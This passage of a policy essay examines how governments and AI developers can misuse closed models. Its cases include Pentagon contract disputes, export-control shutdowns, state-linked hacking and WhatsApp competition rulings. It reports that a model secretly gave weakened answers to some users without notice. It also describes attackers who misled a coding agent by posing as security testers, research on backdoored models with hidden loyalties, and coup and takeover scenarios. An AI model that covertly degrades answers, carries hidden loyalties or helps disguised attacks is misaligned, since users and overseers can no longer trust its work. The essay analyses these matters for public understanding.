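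OpenAI amended the agreement after a weekend of criticism. GigaLaw's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance* reports that the new text forbids intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans, in line with federal laws named in the contract. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI adds new guardrails to Pentagon deal after US surveillance backlash* reports that the ban also covers personal data bought from brokers and that the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

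The Intercept (2026) objected that the public has to take all this on trust. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that American governments have stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. That criticism is hard to answer when a limit refers to existing law, because the government's own lawyers usually interpret that law first, often in secret. The word "intentional" may also allow some collection of Americans' messages, since a programme aimed at foreigners can pick them up incidentally. OpenAI may have won real protections, but nobody outside the company and the department can verify them.

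### Two laws and two answers

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained to the appeals court in Washington. The courts have disagreed at every stage.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Blocked the label temporarily |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Refused to suspend the label |
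| 27 August | District court, California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Found for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

In August, the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The department set out its official justification in a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of the three disputed actions. The main argument was that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude inside military systems, but the government's lawyers later backed away from this. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust a company that had been so hostile in the press. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating after the ban, and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. She thought a government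 that truly feared sabotage would not have done this.

The appeals court in Washington interpreted the other statute more favorably to the department. Its majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its information systems, whether the department or its contractors put it there. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority also thought weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

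The rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin found no lawful basis for the wider boycott, which would have stopped contractors from using Claude even for payroll. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, insisted that the label still applied across the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

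The dispute is strong evidence that a government will use its buying power against a developer's limits. It is weaker evidence of political misuse by the state, because nobody has shown that the department used any model for the purposes Anthropic feared. The clearest abuse in the record is the retaliation that Lin identified.

### Asking for the records

A government can also misuse a closed model by reading what other people typed into it. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators were looking for the operator of child-abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about some of his prompts. Few people would object to that search, but the same power would let a less scrupulous prosecutor ask for everything a protest organiser had typed, including drafts and confessions never sent to anyone. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American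 authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, so they can seek a Brazilian user's data even if it is stored in São Paulo.

There is little public evidence that governments have used chatbot records against political opponents. This is only mildly reassuring, because secret intelligence orders would leave few traces.

A government can demand the same logs that a company keeps to protect against misuse. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and block attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that this requirement hurt the company with customers. Storing conversations for less time, or not at all, protects dissidents because a government can obtain less, but it also protects hackers because the company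 has less to search for signs of an attack.

### Switching off a model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

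The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order deprived users of a powerful service without keeping the hacking technique from anyone. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its side.

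The most likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends these letters about particular buyers of chips in China, but it had never used one this broadly, to cut off every foreigner.

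Anthropic and the government settled the matter in less than three weeks, though Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned for all users the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing, and an advance look at its misuse reports.

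Just Security noted speculation that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic over the Pentagon contract. The public facts are at least as consistent with a genuine, perhaps mistaken, security fear. The complaint began with another company's researchers, and the government soon restrained OpenAI too, which had given the Pentagon what it wanted. Anthropic believes that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but it objected that this order did not follow such a process. The secrecy makes it hard to tell a safety measure from a reprisal.

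### A licence in all but name

Only ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models and stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. Even this mild scheme had nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled a signing in May about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, called the president. Sacks reportedly shared the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime.

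Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, thinks this is what happened. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he wrote for the Center for American Progress in August, gives the full reasoning. It argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may use it. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that the export order turned every later request into an implicit threat.

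OpenAI's next release is the best evidence for this view. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this limit, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion as Conner in June. This agreement matters because the Center for American Progress opposes Trump and might be expected to object.

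The American arrangement affects companies much as licensing would, but it lacks an ordinary licence's published conditions and the right of applicants who meet them to appeal against a refusal. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The worry is what a president could do with the same power in secret. For example, officials could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but exclude the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this.

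### Customers abroad

The order formally targeted foreign users, who had no part in the dispute. A company in Berlin that had built Fable into its product lost access without warning or any right of appeal. The immediate damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept working. But the order showed every foreign buyer that an American official could withdraw a service it depended on, over an issue it could neither see nor fix.

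American organisations got Mythos back while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to other partners, including foreign ones. During such a delay, a foreign bank or power company has to search for flaws in its own software with weaker tools. Conner adds that nobody outside the process knows whether the unpublished framework would stop American developers from sharing models with other governments.

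PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that businesses were growing more interested in open models, which customers can keep, including Chinese ones. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from a risk-analysis company, warned that the controls could hand foreign sales to Chinese competitors. Both accounts appeared within a month of the order, so they are better evidence of alarm than of lasting change. Still, each time a government uses closed models as leverage, it gives customers a reason to leave, which weakens that leverage.

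### Hostile states with ordinary accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese agency that wants to use them has to hide its location, for example by using a foreign address or a reseller. The companies search for accounts that do this and publish some of what they find. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

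The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and warning victims. Claude's training to refuse such work had failed, and Anthropic's monitoring caught the group only after it had broken into a few of its targets. In August 2025, Anthropic had described another Chinese operation that used Claude for about nine months against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases.

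Other reports concern political repression. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs and other people whom the police considered "high risk". OpenAI could close the account, but it could not stop the police from building the system with other tools. In a case OpenAI reported in February 2025, users asked ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring protests on Western social media. The tool itself appeared to run on Meta's open-weight Llama, so banning the users from ChatGPT would probably not have disabled it.

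Such reports prove that developers catch some state users, but not what share they catch. A careful operator who asks for translations and small pieces of code may look just like a student. Outsiders usually can't check the attribution either, because the companies keep the accounts and conversations private. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report gave them almost no technical evidence to test. The companies also have reasons to publish cases that make their monitoring look effective.

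The threat reports cover America's rivals far more than America. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, so its investigators could not have reported any abuse there. In June it promised to show threat reports to American officials before publication, which gives it little reason to start reporting such abuse. The reports therefore can't establish whether closed models restrain the governments closest to their developers.

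### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, focuses mainly on those governments and the heads of the companies. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, so a coup fails if enough of them refuse. The paper argues that AI more capable than people at most work would remove this need, so that one person or a very small group could take over even an established democracy.

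A head of government could misuse closed models by replacing soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. This would remove the people whose refusal restrains a ruler. But it would require machines that can arrest people and hold buildings as well as write reports, and today's models act mainly through computers. Replacing an army would also take years and a large budget, so a parliament would have time to object. Surveillance would be easier to automate. A security service that replaces its analysts with AI removes the people who might leak the programme or resign over it, even if its police officers are still human. If a model is supplied for "all lawful uses" and its customer decides what is lawful, the model cannot refuse an order on legal grounds as a soldier can.

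Insiders at a developer could instead train a model with a hidden loyalty that would show only after the army or government had come to rely on the model. Small experiments have shown that something like this is possible. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when a prompt contained a trigger, and the behaviour survived ordinary safety training. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at the same company gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. That result counts against closed models, because most outside inspectors can only query them. But it is much harder to build a loyalty that lasts through years of complicated work, survives later retraining and stays hidden from hundreds of colleagues than to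 build a simple trigger, and nobody has shown that it can be done.

The paper's other route to a coup is exclusive access. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable model for themselves and use it to plan strategy, persuade people, design weapons and break into their opponents' systems. This route depends most directly on models being closed. It also needs a large lead. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which may be too short for a coup with today's models. A few months might be long enough if AI speeds up AI research, and companies' unreleased models may be further ahead. The American review process also gives officials some influence over who gets a model first. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support the review, concede that officials could use it "to pick winners and losers".

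A commenter in the paper's online discussion warns that a person who attempts such a coup may also make it much easier for an AI with its own goals to take over. The plotter has to trust the AI with power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, because the purpose of using AI was to do without them.

All three routes involve future systems, and the paper gives no reliable way to estimate how likely they are. Its main strength is identifying what protects democracies now, which is the need for many people to cooperate. Advances in AI could weaken that protection gradually, without any moment that looks like a coup.

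### The proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to put rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions, terms of use and government contracts, and to enforce those rules even against their own executives. They also want independent checks for hidden loyalties in models, and for several parties to have the most capable systems. They say governments should require official AI to follow the law instead of one leader's wishes, strengthen outside oversight of developers, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

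The Anthropic dispute tests some of this advice. Anthropic's contract already limited surveillance and autonomous killing, and the government responded by driving the company out as a supplier. Buying from several companies makes a hidden loyalty in any one company's model less dangerous, but it also makes each company's refusal less effective. Hegseth told Amodei, correctly, that he had many other vendors. Contractual limits and multiple suppliers can work together as safeguards only if all the suppliers insist on the same limits or a legislature writes those limits into law.

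Giving several parties access to a model creates more possible sources of misuse or theft, because a model that can plan a coup can probably help with other serious crimes. Trusted access schemes are meant to manage this risk, but someone still has to decide who is trustworthy.

### How long can a company refuse?

A company can keep refusing a customer for a long time. Anthropic kept its two limits through a presidential ban and months in court, even though it told judges the cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A smaller company might have given in within a week. But Anthropic's refusal kept only Claude out of the disputed uses, because the department had another supplier on the day the deadline passed.

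Anthropic obeyed the June directive, a direct legal order, the same day, although it thought the directive was mistaken. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the dispute left open whether an American government can compel a developer to supply a model without its limits, or to retrain it. In China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party, a developer would have little chance of resisting either demand.

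A supplier's refusal has some value even when it fails. If the Pentagon had downloaded an open model, no supplier could have objected. Because it wanted Claude, it had to ask Anthropic, and the disagreement became public. Judges examined the government's reasons, and 149 former judges backed Anthropic in a brief to the appeals court in Washington, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. This is an advantage of closed models over open ones, at least in a country with independent courts and a free press.

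But courts are least willing to help in an emergency. When the appeals court refused to suspend the label in April, it gave more weight to avoiding interference with the military during an active conflict than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

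## How can companies abuse their control of closed models?

Every developer of a closed model has power over the customers who build products on it, because it sets the terms, can change them, and may sell a competing product. Anthropic, for example, was the weaker party in its fight with the Pentagon but is the stronger one when it deals with a start-up that has built a product on Claude. Most uses of this power are ordinary business, since a company can usually choose its customers and keep its best tools for itself. The known cases differ considerably in how close they come to abuse.

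### Cutting off a customer

Windsurf, which makes an AI coding program, relied heavily on Claude in the spring of 2025, although Anthropic sold a competing program, Claude Code. Then news broke that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic withdrew almost all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay. Other suppliers could provide some capacity, but not enough, so Windsurf stopped offering these models to free and trial users unless they had their own Anthropic accounts. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini to keep customers.

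Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons. He said the company was short of computing power and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The shortage may well have been real, but Kaplan confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason.

The OpenAI deal collapsed, Google hired away some of Windsurf's staff, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 14 July that Windsurf would get full access to the latest Claude models under its new owner. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) confirmed that by 23 July Windsurf was again offering Claude Sonnet 4 directly to paying customers. The exclusion lasted about six weeks, and there is no sign that it caused the OpenAI deal to fail.

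Few people would expect a company to supply its main competitor, but Windsurf was still independent when it lost access. It regained access when a different buyer came along, which suggests that Anthropic objected to the prospective owner rather than to anything Windsurf had done. A start-up that depends on one closed model therefore has to consider whether the model's developer will approve of a buyer, which gives the developer some influence over the start-up's sale.

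### Terms against building a competitor

A few weeks later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. Its terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product", according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code while preparing to launch GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had also connected Claude to its own internal tools. OpenAI replied that it had used Claude only for standard comparisons between models and for safety work, according to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025).

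Both accounts could be true, because a developer that compares its model's answers with a rival's learns where its own model is unsafe and also where it is worse. Either way, this is weak evidence of abuse, because OpenAI had its own frontier models and mainly lost a convenient tool and a model to compare against.

The same kind of clause could do more harm to a small customer. A general-purpose model can be used for almost any office task, so its developer can enter almost any software market. If the developer launches a legal research service, a law start-up that has been a customer for two years becomes a competitor without having changed anything. Read literally, the clause would then let the developer end the start-up's access.

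### The dispute over distillation

A ban on building competing products also covers distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation is much cheaper than working out from scratch what good answers look like, because another company has already paid for that work.

Closed developers regard large-scale distillation as misappropriation. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the full cost of training a frontier model now runs into billions of dollars. A closed developer recovers that money by selling access. If a competitor can copy much of the result within weeks and give it away, investors have less reason to pay for the next model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, similarly thinks that open models in general slow progress because they discourage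 investment at the frontier.

On 22 July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, he alleged that Moonshot had used a platform designed to escape detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions were possible.

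The dates limit how much Fable can have contributed. Before K3 went on sale on 16 July, the public had been able to use Fable for only about eighteen days, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. In that time Moonshot could have collected millions of answers and used them to improve a nearly finished model, but it could hardly have trained such a large model from scratch. The charge is still an allegation, and Moonshot published the weights of a successor in November despite it.

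Defenders of distillation point out that it is a standard technique, which developers have used for about a decade to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Closed developers also trained their models on books and websites whose authors had never agreed to it, so it is awkward for them to object when others train on their outputs. Banning distillation from closed models also makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, because they have to pay experts to write training examples instead, which established companies can afford much more easily.

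Truth on the Market adds that the alleged misconduct consisted of fraudulent access and smuggled chips, neither of which has much to do with open weights. This seems right, and the word "distillation" also covers conduct that involves no fraud. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names to get round a block has deceived its supplier, whatever it does with the answers. But a broadly written clause also forbids a university team from training a small chatbot on a few thousand answers it paid for openly, though this deceives nobody. Developers also have less legal protection than the word "theft" implies. American copyright law protects only work with a human author, so developers have to rely mostly on their contracts, which don't bind a stranger who finds the answers online.

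A rule against large-scale copying by deception would protect most of what developers have invested. A broader ban on training any competing model on a closed model's answers would also protect them from honest competitors.

### Fable's hidden limits

Anthropic's terms tell customers what they may not do, and with Fable 5 it also built a restriction into the product without showing it to the users it affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph deep in the model's 319-page system card, the document that sets out its abilities and safety tests. According to that paragraph, Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users who asked about hacking or biology saw a notice that a less powerful model had taken over, but AI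 developers saw no notice.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). These percentages are a poor measure of the effect on competition, because the limits targeted the very few customers who try to build a frontier model.

The system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said Anthropic feared speeding up AI development in general, and in particular helping other developers build dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". This is a serious concern, but the limit did not fit it well, because it depended on the subject of a request and not on the sender's safeguards. A university group studying how to make training safer could presumably trigger it as easily as a reckless competitor.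 Trusted access, which Anthropic already used for hacking skills, would have addressed the concern better.

The reaction was fierce, even among some people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Within about a day of the release, the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. According to Willison, flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and customers' software would receive a reason for each refusal. He would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely, but the company kept it.

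Anthropic's hidden limits are the clearest case of a developer wronging its customers, because Anthropic itself described the practice and then apologised. A researcher who received a weakened answer might have spent weeks on a failed experiment and blamed her own idea. But no court or regulator has found that the limits broke any law, and nothing shows that Anthropic's safety motive was insincere. A visible refusal is much easier to defend, since the customer can take the question elsewhere.

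### Keeping the best model for oneself

Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, also objected, Goldman reports, that Anthropic would keep using Fable, its top model, for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried. If a model can speed up building its successor, the company that keeps it gets the next model sooner, then uses that one to build the one after. A lead of a few months could then grow, even if every competitor were equally talented. Anthropic has acknowledged this speedup itself, justifying the limits in its system card by citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development.

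Howard's objection applies to only part of Anthropic's reasoning. A company that worries about the overall pace of AI can't reduce it much by slowing others while exempting itself. But the exemption makes sense if the company worries that others will be careless and believes that it will be careful. Outsiders then have to take the company's word that it will be.

A developer can keep a model to itself without doing wrong, just as a manufacturer can use a better machine in its own factory without selling it. The developer may also have good reason not to sell, as Anthropic had with Mythos. AI is different because outsiders can learn so little about a model that stays inside the company. Customers can't complain about it and independent researchers can't test it. Asawa and Gonzalez note in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that even when outsiders evaluate a model, the developer decides who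 gets access, what they may study, and how much of the results the public sees. Konwinski adds that the universities behind many of the basic discoveries can barely get access to the best systems built on them. He wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists to work near the frontier, but admits that its budget would never match those of the largest companies.

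### Safety rules that rivals cannot afford

A developer can also persuade a government to adopt rules that exclude its competitors. Suppose a law requires every new model to pass tests that cost $10 million. A company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million in sales would spend all of its revenue. Other rules would exclude open models regardless of how much their developers spent. For example, a company that publishes its model's weights cannot comply with a requirement that developers be able to cut off users who misuse their models.

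Critics have often accused Anthropic of wanting such rules. The accusations intensified in July 2026, after the company declined to sign an industry letter defending open-weight models. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was among those who said the company was using safety to protect its business. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He conceded that a ban would shield American developers like Anthropic from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

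The measures he does support would also help Anthropic. Restricting China's supply of chips and stopping large-scale distillation would slow down its cheapest competitors. Mandatory testing would apply to both open and closed models, but its effect on open models depends on what counts as a pass. If a dangerous model passes only when users can't remove its safeguards, no open-weight model that capable will pass, and the test becomes a ban. This wouldn't show that its supporters were acting in bad faith, because anyone who sincerely thought such models too dangerous to publish would want that result.

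If someone would profit from a conclusion, that is a good reason to distrust their unsupported word, but it doesn't weaken an argument whose premises other people can check. British and American government testers, who have no model to sell, have checked some of these premises. They found that open models have weak safeguards and are only a short time behind closed models at hacking, which supports the claim that there is a risk. These findings don't show that any particular law is needed to deal with the risk, or that such a law has to be expensive to obey.

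Academic researchers Asawa and Gonzalez think the debate has a built-in conflict of interest, because the companies that would gain from strict rules also know most about what frontier models can do. They don't accuse the companies of bad faith, but they think it naive to take the companies' advice on regulation at face value. They propose independent institutions with enough expertise to advise governments. Such institutions would presumably employ researchers like them, which gives them an interest too. So do other critics, including Nvidia, whose chief executive organised the industry letter and which sells chips to people who run open models.

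The Fable episode damaged the safety case more than any lobbying had. Ball, then at a think tank, wrote that the hidden limits greatly strengthened the argument that safety had been hype to justify monopoly. That inference is doubtful, since a company can be right about a danger and still respond to it badly. But governments and customers can't check most of what a closed developer tells them, so they have to judge it partly by its conduct. Anthropic has also sometimes sacrificed business for its principles, most obviously when it gave up Pentagon contracts, which is hard to explain if safety is only a sales technique.

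### Meta and WhatsApp

The most advanced competition case concerns Meta's messaging app, WhatsApp. Businesses can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an interface, which rival AI assistants could use until October 2025 to answer people inside the app. On 15 October, Meta introduced terms that banned general-purpose assistants from the interface and left only its own, Meta AI. The ban would have shut out companies such as Luzia, Perplexity and Poke.com, according to MLex's *Meta gets interim order in Italy to suspend AI chatbot policy* (2025).

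The Italian Competition Authority acted first. It had been investigating Meta since July for building Meta AI into WhatsApp and displaying it more prominently than competing services. On 24 December, before the ban took full effect, it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, as set out in its *A576* (2025). Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said that chatbots had strained systems never designed for them, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots* (2025).

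In March 2026, Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, decided that the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. Meta objected that OpenAI and other giants would now get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection has some merit, since a company does not normally have to serve its rivals for free. But Meta had chosen to do so until it had a competing assistant to promote. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, also said the fee was too high for competitors to survive, though she gave no figures.

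The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says that Meta has abused a dominant position "at first sight", which is the legal standard for a temporary order. It means that abuse looks likely enough to justify protecting competitors during the investigation. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Italy has closed its own case because the Commission took it over, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, as its lawyers at Slaughter and May announced. On 9 December, Euronews' *UK launches investigation into Meta’s AI dominance on WhatsApp* (2026) reported that the British competition authority had begun its own inquiry. Two authorities have found that Meta probably broke the law, but nobody has yet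 proved it.

Meta's power here comes from owning WhatsApp, not from keeping a model's weights secret. It has published open-weight models for years, and it could publish Meta AI's weights and still keep competitors out of WhatsApp.

### Would closed rivals and competition law be enough?

If several companies sell closed models of similar quality, a customer mistreated by one can switch to another. The cases above partly support this. Windsurf could offer its users Gemini when it lost Claude, and Anthropic dropped its hidden limits within about a day, when angry customers had other models to choose from. Competition law could then deal with abuses that rivalry failed to prevent. On this view, limiting these abuses does not require anyone to publish model weights.

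Competition between AI companies protects their customers better than it protects new developers. Google was willing to sell to Windsurf because it gained a customer. But it would gain nothing by helping a new company train a competitor to Gemini, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no more reason to help. Frontier models also cost billions of dollars to build, so few companies sell them. If three or four companies all put the same restriction in their contracts, even without colluding, a customer who objects to it has no other seller to turn to.

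Competition law has the same gap. The European rule against abuse applies only to a company that dominates its market. The Commission thinks WhatsApp has dominated messaging since at least January 2023, so the rule plausibly applies to Meta there. It would be much harder to show that Anthropic dominates the market for models while OpenAI and Google compete with it so closely. Yet losing access to a model can badly hurt a start-up that has spent two years adapting its product to it, even if there are three good alternatives. As long as the developers compete, competition law will mostly leave their treatment of such customers to their contracts.

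Speed is the other difficulty. Italy suspended Meta's terms quickly, in ten weeks, but its order covered only Italy. The Commission's order came almost eight months after the policy, and was only its second use of that power under the current rules. As Ribera put it, "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". Eight months has usually been long enough for the best open models to catch up with the closed models that led at the start. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission eventually rejected Meta's defences, including the claims that assistants did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban. But a small company that had depended on WhatsApp might not have survived long enough to benefit.

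### Do open models restrain closed ones?

Open models could add competitors that no closed developer can cut off. The most direct evidence that they do comes from prices. Two teams of economists (Demirer and colleagues, and Nagle and Yue) found in 2025 that open models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. In one online marketplace that Demirer and colleagues studied, the market shares of open and closed models changed with their relative prices and abilities, as one would expect if customers treat them as substitutes.

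*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines whether financial markets react differently to releases of open and closed models. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi had found that yields on long-term American government bonds, the return investors demand for lending, fell around the release of major models, almost all of which were closed. Björkegren extended the sample to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed.

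The releases often came so close together that a single day could fall shortly after one and shortly before another. He therefore estimated all the effects at once, with a model that amounts to this:

daily change in yield = general trend + effects of open releases within 15 trading days + effects of closed releases within 15 trading days + noise

He then added up the daily effects from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it. The figures for 30-year bonds are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if releases had no effect.

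| Type of release | Ordinary government bonds | Inflation-protected government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Down 13–18 (p 0.01 or below) | Down 7–10 (p 0.03–0.16) |
| Open | Up 11–15 (p 0.04–0.08) | Up 7–9 (p 0.08–0.19) |
| Difference | 27–30 (p below 0.01) | 15–18 (p 0.01–0.04) |

When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the two effects cancelled out. The difference between them did not depend on any single release, and he could not explain it by how good the models were, how far they trailed the frontier, or whether the open ones came from China. The rise after open releases is the less certain of the two effects, because in some checks he could hardly distinguish it from the general trend.

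The study suggests that investors expect open and closed AI to affect the economy differently, but it doesn't show how. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, lead more companies to borrow and invest, or make both extreme abundance and catastrophe more likely. Björkegren also warns that the sample is small and that the release dates might coincide with other news.

Share prices would be better evidence of competition, because a closed developer that loses pricing power should be worth less. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. But many of these differences were not statistically significant, and when the later releases were included, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases. These companies are also poor test cases, because Nvidia sells chips to both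 open and closed developers, and Meta published many of the open models itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most to lose, had no publicly traded shares in that period.

Amodei conceded that a ban on open models would shield companies like his from competition. This may be better evidence than the bond market, since he had an interest in playing the effect down. But the size of the price difference suggests that open models restrain closed developers' prices only to a limited extent. If customers saw open and closed models of equal ability as interchangeable, closed developers could not charge several times as much. Some customers are probably paying for convenience, support or a name they trust. Others need abilities that only the newest closed models have, and a cheap open model that will match those abilities in six months does little to lower the price they pay today.

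## Does open release prevent corporate abuse?

Open models put only limited pressure on the prices of closed ones, but they can protect customers from other risks. The developer of a closed model can cut a customer off, change the terms or read what the customer sends. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids all three risks for as long as it keeps using that model. It still depends on other companies for most of what it needs, and some of them earn more when models are free.

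### What a developer gives up

AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives an everyday example of dependence on a closed developer. Anthropic had just retired two Claude models, so every application that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop working. The retirement was routine, not abusive, but the customers had no say in it. A company that runs its own copy of an open model decides when to replace it.

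Most customers would rather rent a model than run one, and open weights help them too. Seven hosting services offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta published its weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If one host raises its price, a customer can get the same model from another with much less retesting than a switch from Claude to Gemini would need, though either host can still read what the customer sends it.

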